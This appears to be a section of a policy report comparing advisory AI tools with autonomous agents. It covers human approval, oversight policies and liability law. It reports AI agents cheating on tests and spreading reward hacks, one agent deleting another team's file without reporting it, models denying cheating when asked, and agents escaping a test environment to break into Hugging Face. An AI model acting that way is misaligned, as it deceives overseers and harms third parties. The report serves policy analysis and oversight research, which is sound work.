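The spread of agents counts against Karnofsky's picture of tools as the default, but it doesn't refute the recommendation that society should keep its most powerful systems advisory, since a product can be popular without being safe. The limited evidence from outside software suggests that many organisations can still keep their systems advisory without giving up much they already rely on.

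Gwern's economic argument has more support so far in software engineering than elsewhere. Work there is easy to check, and regular users often stop approving each step. Most of the detailed usage data are about a year old, and METR's time horizon has grown from about five hours to a working week since Claude Opus 4.5, so people may well delegate more now. None of these figures tests the further claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that training for results produces drive, since usage records don't reveal a model's goals.

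The view that autonomy is a matter of degree describes today's products most accurately. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capabilities, and Breeze and ChatGPT Agent support this. Claude Code's records show that users also help set that level. But this evidence doesn't establish that limits on deployment would restrain a much more capable system, and most developers publish too little about their limits for a regulator to tell whether they work.

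In a better test, several developers would repeat Anthropic's study every year, counting whole jobs instead of tool calls and recording who approved the irreversible actions. If human approval became rarer in medicine, law and finance as models improved, even in companies that were liable for their own mistakes, then Gwern was right about the pressure to turn tools into agents, and only a legal requirement would keep these systems advisory. If approval stayed common in those fields while models became far more capable, governments could rely more on deployment rules. AI companies should report their internal use separately, because their researchers could start letting agents choose which experiments to run long before a hospital lets one choose a treatment.

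## Can human approval keep a powerful system safe?

Doctors and lawyers who have to approve everything an AI system proposes can protect people only if they notice the bad proposals. With a tool, the person's decision is the main safety barrier. A wrong dose reaches the patient only if a doctor prescribes it, so safety depends heavily on what the doctor knows and how closely she checks the proposal. An agent can place the order itself, so safety depends on permissions that limit what it can reach, logs of what it did, monitoring while it works and a way to stop it.

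Many agents also ask a person for approval before they act. The best evidence so far suggests that this mostly doesn't give them the safety of a tool, at least when people face dozens of requests a day. Reviewers probably do better with a few large decisions, or with results that they can check.

### An experiment with planted commands

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well this works. A research firm hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

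Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode did equally well throughout.

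Anthropic also counted how often one check caught what the other missed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught six. These numbers are small, but the commands that the classifier missed may well have been harder for people to catch too.

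Records of real use show a similar lack of attention. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate isn't alarming by itself, but Anthropic thinks many users approve without reading. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole jobs. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

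These results call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if customers let the agent run for longer. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live database. Anthropic's article also doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions, so it lets most work through, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were necessary.

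A second comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial task, but a model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own settings, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

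Still, to match the automated check in the experiment, an engineer guarding her own code would have to be more than six times as likely as the testers to catch a dangerous command.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. People therefore see fewer requests, and the ones they see are more likely to need attention.

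The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That kind of limit works even if nobody is paying attention.

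The experiment tested approval of an agent's actions, so it is less direct evidence about tools. Someone using a tool has to carry out the recommendation herself, which takes longer than clicking to approve it and may give her time to notice a mistake. But copying a suggested dose into a prescription form doesn't take much longer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that people who receive AI advice will eventually stop using their own judgement and rubber-stamp it. They leave the organisations involved to prevent this through training and procedures.

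### When the system knows more than its reviewer

Even a careful reviewer has to be able to tell which proposals are wrong. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced a study in *Science* that shows how hard this could become. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with access to reference materials.

The test imitates how a doctor works through a case. As Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*, the system or physician starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests. One program answers from the case file and invents a realistic result if the file doesn't contain one. Another scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or higher counts as correct. MAI-DxO chooses its questions with the help of a simulated panel of clinical experts, according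 to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

The hard cases were 304 unusual ones from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without textbooks or online references scored 22% on them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, but a hospital would probably call in specialists for a baffling case. The study also used simulations, so it doesn't show that patients would do better.

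It also does not report how well physicians judge the system's answers, which is the figure that matters most for approval. Recognising a correct diagnosis may be much easier than finding it. Once a system suggests a rare disease, a doctor can read about it and order a test for it.

A simple formula shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrules. The share of final answers that are correct is then

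*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose the system is right in 83 of 100 cases, and the doctor corrects 36% of its 17 mistakes, or about six. If she also overrules 5% of its correct answers, she spoils about four, and the number of correct decisions rises to 85. If she overrules 10%, she spoils about eight, and the number falls to 81. Suppose a newer system is right in 95 cases. The same doctor corrects about two of its five mistakes, but even if she overrules only 5% of its correct answers, she spoils nearly five, and the number falls to 92. A reviewer whose habits stay the same can therefore go from helping to doing harm because the system has improved.

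She may correct fewer than 36% of the mistakes, since the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than average for her too. But the formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad and only allows her to accept an answer or replace it. In practice, she can delay a dangerous treatment and order another test without knowing the right diagnosis. She may also have information the system lacks, such as that the patient refuses surgery or that a nurse mislabelled the blood sample.

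A person also does not need to be cleverer than the system to refuse an order. If a police chief asks an AI system for a list of protesters to arrest, the officers who receive the list can still see that the arrests are wrong. An agent that carried out the whole operation would not need the officers' cooperation. For preventing misuse by those in charge, the number of people who must cooperate may therefore matter more than their expertise.

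### Ways to make review more useful

Asking reviewers about plans instead of single steps is one way to get more from them. Plans come up less often, and usually when the person is already thinking about the job. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch the dangerous ones, since a user may reject a safe plan because it isn't what she wanted.

Plans also go out of date as the agent learns more. Approving a plan is therefore more useful if software checks the agent's later actions against it and requests new approval when they depart from it. An agent with permission to tidy up a test database, for instance, should need new approval before it touches the live one.

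Reviewers can also check results, even ones they couldn't have produced themselves. Few fields have a check as strong as Lean, but an accountant can see whether the totals match the bank statements, and a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. But an agent may learn to pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that reward hacking can spread between agents. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents based on six frontier models could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

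An AI reviewer's rejection of a cheat helped less than one might expect, as 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheat still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a different problem with an empty record 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had previously seen only an empty record.

A reviewer who catches a cheat and moves on may therefore leave the problem in place. Companies that run teams of agents should probably remove rejected work from the shared record and keep some of their tests hidden. Judging agents one at a time may also be inadequate, because in Vaid's results, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat.

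A third approach is for the doctor and the system to make their diagnoses independently. The doctor could record hers before seeing the system's, then order more tests if the two disagree. This would take a lot of time on the very hard cases. If the system scores 83% and the doctor 36%, the system must be right and the doctor wrong in at least 47 of 100 cases. By the same reasoning, they would disagree on at least 33 of 100 emergency cases. A hospital could reserve the method for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

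The AI can also give the second opinion. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), from the medical reference service epocrates, recommends this role for advanced language models after a separate study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians. It advises using them only in addition to a doctor's judgement until researchers have tested them on new patients. Microsoft plans such a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the patients independently.

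### Some agents need more watching than others

How much supervision an agent needs also depends on how often it does something nobody asked for. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test covers cheating on ordinary tasks, and the tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports some of these results, including the worst ones.

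| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer's name is a poor guide, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which a user asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. An approval request might not have helped, because deleting a large file to free up space would have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know about the other team.

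Choosing a better agent can reduce cheating more than adding a check to a worse one. Given 1,000 jobs like Gray Swan's, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about eight and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about 628. A check that caught 89% of Gemini's cheating would still miss about 69 cases. The rates in everyday work are probably different, because Gray Swan's scenarios are only a small sample of what agents do. But the differences between models are large enough that one approval rule for every agent makes little sense. A regulator could give more freedom to agents that do well on such tests, provided the tests stay private so that developers can't train for them.

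### Which oversight policies survive the change

| Policy | If systems are tools | If systems are agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory approval of each step | Cheap, and keeps a person in charge | Weak, and may displace better checks | Reverses |
| Training and time for reviewers | Essential | Useful for a few major decisions | Changes in value |
| Activity logs | Useful after accidents and misuse | Essential | Robust, worth more for agents |
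| Agent identifiers | No use | Useful | Reverses |
| Shutdown duties | Little use | Essential | Reverses |
| Incident reporting | Useful | Useful | Robust |
| Pre-release testing | Useful | Useful but harder to do well | Robust |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Useful | Useful | Robust |

With a tool, a law that requires a person to approve each step adds almost no work, because a person already carries out every action. Its main effect is to stop an employer from removing that person later. With an agent on a long job, the same law would take a lot of people's time and catch few mistakes. It could make things worse if a company relied on the approvals instead of an automated check, or if annoyed employees switched the requests off. A narrower law would work for both tools and agents by requiring human approval only for actions that are serious and hard to undo, such as large payments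 or the deletion of patient records, much as Singapore's framework recommends.

Training and time for reviewers are most valuable where people make every decision. The physicians' scores rose from 22% to 36% when they had reference materials, which suggests that resources can make a real difference. A hospital could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally plant a bad recommendation to see whether staff notice it, as airports do with images of weapons in luggage scanners. A regulator would then have a measured detection rate, which is much better evidence than a signature. If the hospital moved to agents, it would need fewer people to approve routine steps and more to set permissions and investigate alarms.

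Logs matter more with agents because asking an agent what it did is unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked. Reed and colleagues add that a model's explanation of its own reasoning can be plausible but false. They also argue that supervising AI afterwards no longer manages risk effectively when it acts autonomously, so a person or program has to watch the logs while the agent is working. For a tool, a record of the question, the answer and what the person did next would help explain an accident. But such records can contain medical secrets or legal advice, so the law should limit who may read them and how long companies may keep them.

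An agent identifier is a label that shows websites and other agents which system they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. If an agent floods a booking site with false reservations, the site can use the label to block it and find its operator. Someone who acts on a tool's advice makes the booking in her own name, so there would be no agent to label.

Shutting down a tool doesn't undo the advice it has already given, so the nearest equivalent of a shutdown duty is a product recall. If a drug-dosing system is found to contain an error, its supplier should withdraw that version and warn every hospital that used it. A legislature could cover both tools and agents with a single duty requiring companies to stop a faulty system, then trace and correct whatever it has already done or recommended. This duty would be useful whichever kind of system comes first, though it depends on good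 logs.

Incident reporting helps in both cases because it shows regulators which failures keep happening. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and hid something. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from public posts. A language model rated about a fifth of them as significant or severe, but nobody has verified the complaints. Neither collection shows how often agents fail, because neither counts the jobs that went well.

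Both collections are about agents. Accidents with tools are harder to find because a person acts on the tool's advice. For example, a hospital may record a wrong dose as the doctor's error without mentioning the software that suggested it. A reporting law should therefore require reports to include what any AI system recommended, as well as what it did. Whether the doctor or the supplier is legally responsible can be decided after the facts are known.

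Testing before release is also worth funding for both tools and agents, but the tests have to differ. For a tool, testers need to check whether its answers are accurate, whether it gives out dangerous information and how people make decisions when they use it. For an agent, they need to watch it do long jobs with the same software and permissions that customers will use. Since cheating can spread among agents, they also need to test them in groups.

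Agents can make their own test results unreliable by cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports cheating in all its capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the task. Efroni (2026) argues in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting such cheating. To address this, Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

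The tests can be dangerous too. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. Laboratories that test agents therefore need strict limits on network access. Such limits matter much less for a system that can only output text.

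Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies can see what tests of a finished product can't show, such as how the company trains a model and what its staff let it do. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

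These arrangements are robust because evaluators can change what they examine as the systems change. If a company's most powerful model only gives advice, they can check whether its training rewarded it for influencing people and who at the company may consult it. If it runs as an agent, they can check its permissions and read its logs. The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous, since bank examiners have legal powers, while METR and the others have access because the companies agreed to it. A legislature that wanted to depend on such evaluators would have to give them a right of access that a company couldn't withdraw after a critical report.

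## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm?

Even with good oversight, AI systems will sometimes injure patients, delete files or lose other people's money. Liability law determines when a victim can make somebody else pay for the damage. It also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. If the system is a tool, the victim can usually point to a person who acted on its advice, but if an agent chose the harmful act, the victim may struggle to show that anyone did anything wrong.

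### Four ways to sue

Suppose an AI system recommends drug doses to a hospital's doctors, and a patient receives ten times too much. Her lawyers could try four kinds of rule:

- Negligence makes people pay for the harm their carelessness causes. The patient might show that the doctor never read the recommendation, or that the developer skipped an obvious test.
- Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product. She might show that the software misplaces decimal points.
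- Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work. If the doctor was careless, the hospital pays, even if its managers did everything right.
- Strict liability makes whoever carries on a dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Courts have long applied it to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

Only strict liability spares her from having to find a fault in somebody's conduct or in the software.

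### How a doctor's decision shifts the blame

If an AI system only recommends a dose, the developer can argue that the doctor caused the patient's injury by prescribing it. American courts already accept a similar argument about prescription drugs. A manufacturer generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, about side effects, because the doctor is supposed to weigh the risks.

The RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would apply much the same division to AI. Developers who disclosed details such as their training data and evaluation methods would get some protection from lawsuits. A doctor who misread an AI-generated treatment plan would remain liable, VentureBeat reports. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project tentatively endorsed the bill but complained that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret. That would be bad for transparency, but it might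 not leave an injured patient worse off, since she could then sue the developer.

This division is fair only if the doctor can recognise a bad dose, and reviewers often miss errors. A developer that sells its system to busy hospitals can expect doctors to rely on it, so a court may decide that the developer and the doctor share the blame. Sometimes the developer is the main defendant, even when its tool can only converse. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide, and the court let a product liability claim against the developer proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

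### Why fault is harder to show with an agent

Now suppose the system places the drug orders itself. No doctor chose the dose, so the patient's lawyers have to examine the decisions of the managers who set the system's permissions and the engineers who trained the model. Reed and colleagues explain why the developer, the company that adapts the model for hospitals, and the hospital may each have the defence that they acted reasonably on what they knew. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a particular hospital will use it. The company that adapts the model often has less technical skill than the developer. The hospital knows its patients but may never hear about a failure that the developer found in testing, because companies tend to keep such findings confidential.

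Foreseeability is another obstacle. A careless defendant generally pays only for the kinds of harm a reasonable person would have foreseen. An agent's user sets the goal but the agent works out the steps, so perhaps nobody imagined the step that did the damage. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works.

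Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, and anyone who lets software order drugs can foresee a wrong dose. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI reported that its own agents were involved (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), is a harder case because OpenAI could have argued that nobody expected a test to end in a break-in at another company. The next developer could hardly argue that, so each published incident makes negligence a little easier to prove.

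### A million dollars of harm a year

Liability rules also differ in which precautions they encourage. Suppose errors in the hospital's drug-ordering system cause $1 million of harm a year. The developer could prevent 80% of it by spending $300,000 a year on better testing and design. The hospital could prevent 50% by spending $400,000 on reviewing orders.

| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining harm | Total cost |
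|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hospital review only | $400,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Developer's work only | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Both | $700,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |

If only the hospital is liable, it pays for review, because review lowers the total cost from $1 million to $900,000. If only the developer is liable, it improves the software, and the total falls to $500,000. Doing both is worse than improving the software alone. Even if review still catches half of the remaining errors, the hospital spends $400,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm.

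Negligence and strict liability can lead to the same precautions but differ in who pays for the accidents that still happen. Suppose a developer can spend $300,000 on a precaution that prevents $800,000 of harm to patients but leaves another $200,000. American judges often find a defendant negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it prevented, so the developer has to spend the money. It has then taken reasonable care, and the patients bear the remaining $200,000 themselves. Under strict liability, the developer pays that too, and patients don't have to prove that a better design was available, which is hard when the developer holds most of the evidence.

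In theory, a contract between the hospital and the developer can lead to the cheapest result whichever one the law makes liable. If only the hospital is liable, for example, it could offer the developer $500,000 a year to improve the software. The hospital would then pay $700,000 in all instead of $900,000, and the developer would make a $200,000 profit. But the hospital has to know that the improvement is possible, and a developer with thousands of customers may not want to negotiate with one of them.

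A contract can also undo a good liability rule. If the law makes the developer liable but the sales contract requires the hospital to reimburse the developer, the developer no longer has a reason to spend the $300,000. The hospital goes back to reviewing orders, and the total cost returns to $900,000.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objects in a model product liability bill that frontier developers (those building the most advanced models) routinely use contracts to shift liability to their customers. According to the bill's findings, they do this despite having almost exclusive access to the design choices and test results that determine whether a model is safe. The institute's separate model bill on strict liability (2026) would void contracts that force others to reimburse a frontier developer. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of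 March 2026 is milder and would make terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

A developer could respond to such a ban by raising its prices to cover the damages it expects to pay. The hospital would then bear much of the cost, but the developer would still save money every time it prevented an accident.

Review may become much less effective when the system places orders itself. If the staff who approve its orders caught only 14% of the errors, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, review would cost $400,000 and prevent $140,000 of harm. A hospital that was solely liable would either stop reviewing and pay for the full $1 million of harm, or stop using the system. The case for making the developer liable is therefore stronger with an agent.

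But the hospital can still reduce the harm by restricting what the agent may order. Suppose a fixed limit on doses costs $50,000 and prevents half of the $200,000 of harm that remains after the developer's improvements. The total cost falls to $450,000, the lowest figure so far. A hospital that never pays for accidents has little reason to set such a limit. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill exempts deployers and users completely, which protects small organisations but removes this incentive. Reed and colleagues would instead divide responsibility according to what each party knew, controlled and could have prevented, which fits the example better. The developer could pay by default, with the hospital paying a share if it failed to take a cheap precaution.

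### Does existing law need replacing?

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that many scholars have been too quick to treat AI as unlike anything courts have seen. It can be hard to prove that an AI system caused an injury, but patients have the same difficulty in medical malpractice cases, where a sick person might not have recovered even with good treatment. Courts have found ways to deal with those cases and could adapt those methods to AI.

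One of Herbosch's targeted changes would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, even if its factory was very careful. For a design defect, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. If a dosing system performs badly for children because its training data included too few of them, a child's family would have a much easier claim under Herbosch's classification.

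Herbosch limits his argument to existing and foreseeable systems, which he describes as built for specific tasks. It is convincing for a drug-ordering system. An agent that can attempt almost any office job is less like a traditional product, because its customers rather than its manufacturer decide what it is for.

Many legal rules depend on what a defendant knew or intended, but in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI programs as having no intentions. For instance, an American politician who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. On their view, a chatbot that invents a criminal record for her can't meet that condition. Ayres and Balkin would therefore apply objective standards, such as whether the people who designed and deployed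 the program took reasonable care to reduce the risk.

They add that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. This helps with vicarious liability, which normally requires an employee to have done something wrong. A court could compare the drug-ordering agent's conduct with a careful pharmacist's and make the hospital pay if the agent fell short, without asking what the agent was thinking. The defamation example shows that the proposal also matters for tools, since a false statement can do damage before anyone acts on it.

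Gabriel Weil, another law professor, wants a bigger change because he is worried about catastrophes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, so that strict liability applies. Courts could not collect damages for a disaster that bankrupted the developer or left no functioning courts, so he would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse.

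Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer will never pay anything close to $10 trillion if the catastrophe happens. If the model is also expected to cause ten smaller, related accidents, courts could add $100 million to the damages in each. The developer would then expect to pay $1 billion for the catastrophic risk, which gives it a reason to reduce that risk in advance.

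This would be hard in practice. Courts would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that probability. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation, so a $100 million award for a $1 million accident might not survive an appeal. And the method depends on warning accidents, which seem more likely with agents than with tools. If someone gets dangerous advice from a tool and decides not to follow it, there may be no victim who can sue.

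No-fault compensation instead pays victims without identifying who was to blame. New Zealand has covered accidental injuries this way since 1974, and in exchange victims generally can't sue for compensation. The United States has a fund for people injured by certain vaccines, paid for by a small tax on each dose. A fund financed by a similar tax on medical AI could pay the overdosed patient within months. She wouldn't have to prove whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer made the mistake, so the scheme would work equally well for tools and agents.

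A flat levy charges a careful developer as much as a careless one. In the hospital example, neither party would gain by preventing accidents. A government could charge more to developers with worse records, or let the fund recover money from those who were careless. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for research on how to combine different approaches to liability for agents. Combining a compensation fund with lawsuits against careless companies seems natural, because a fund is good at helping victims and lawsuits are better at changing behaviour.

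### Innovation, bankruptcy and very large losses

Opponents of strict liability mostly fear that it would slow innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, and that the developer of a worthwhile system should be able to cover that cost.

That is true if the developer receives most of the system's benefits, but developers often don't. Suppose a diagnostic system is worth $10 million a year to patients, causes $2 million of harm and earns its developer $1 million. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw the system, and patients would be $8 million worse off. Herbosch calls this mismatch benefit externalization and considers it one of the few respects in which AI needs special treatment. To keep the system available, the developer could raise its price, or the government could subsidise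 it or cap damages. Advice is especially vulnerable to this problem because a developer can avoid most lawsuits over medical answers by making its chatbot refuse to give any, and the people who needed an answer would have nobody to sue.

Liability also does little to deter a company that can't pay. A start-up with $5 million in assets loses no more from a $100 million accident than from a $5 million one. Compulsory insurance, which Weil also favours, deals with this as it does for drivers, by giving the victim someone who can pay and the insurer a reason to check on the developer. In the hospital example, an insurer that could verify the developer's precautions might charge $200,000 a year, plus its own costs, instead of $1 million. The developer would spend $300,000 on precautions to save $800,000 on premiums.

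Another answer is to let injured people sue the deployer when the developer can't pay. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would let a deployer ask a court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). If the developer had gone bankrupt, the injured patient could still sue the hospital, so hospitals would have a reason to avoid suppliers without money or insurance.

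Some losses are too large or too likely to happen together for ordinary insurance. An insurer that covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a separate 1% chance of a $10 million loss, expects to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay far more. If all 1,000 use the same model, and it has a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, the insurer's average cost is still $100 million, but it could owe $10 billion in a single year. Tools carry this risk as well as agents, because one wrong dosing rule could mislead doctors in every hospital. An agent could do the damage faster, before anyone noticed the pattern.

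The American nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool. The law caps their total liability. AI developers could share a pool too, which would give each of them a reason to object when another took reckless risks. But a cap leaves the worst losses with victims or taxpayers, and no payment helps people who have died. For catastrophes, liability can support rules on testing and release but can't replace them.

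### The law in December 2026

The European Union's product liability rules will soon be much better suited to AI. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, and the 1985 directive still governs products released earlier.

The revised directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A company that substantially modifies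 a product takes on the manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to reduce what it owes the injured person.

The directive's treatment of bad advice is less clear, because it also states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. The court held that a reader injured by following the advice could not recover damages under the old directive, because inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper defective. A hospital's dosing system is software, so a patient's claim against its developer looks much stronger. But developers of general chatbots may well argue that they supplied something closer to a newspaper column. Courts will have to decide that question, which doesn't arise when an agent itself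 orders the wrong drug.

The directive also leaves gaps for agents. Only individuals can claim, and not for property used exclusively for work, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national law. The directive may not cover a model that escapes during testing, because the model may not be on the market yet. And unless a country decides otherwise, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so liability can still depend on what was foreseeable.

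A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims with fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes how incidents with agents have since revived the debate, including about harm during testing. She interviewed the European lawmaker Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again.

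The United States has no federal liability law for AI, so victims rely mostly on state law. Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. According to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), the White House wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to enforce safety, but experts doubt that existing American law covers agents that go rogue. If they are right, victims might lose the lawsuits that the policy depends on.

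Members of Congress have offered several remedies:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, under both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, has the details). Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted.
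- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
- The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

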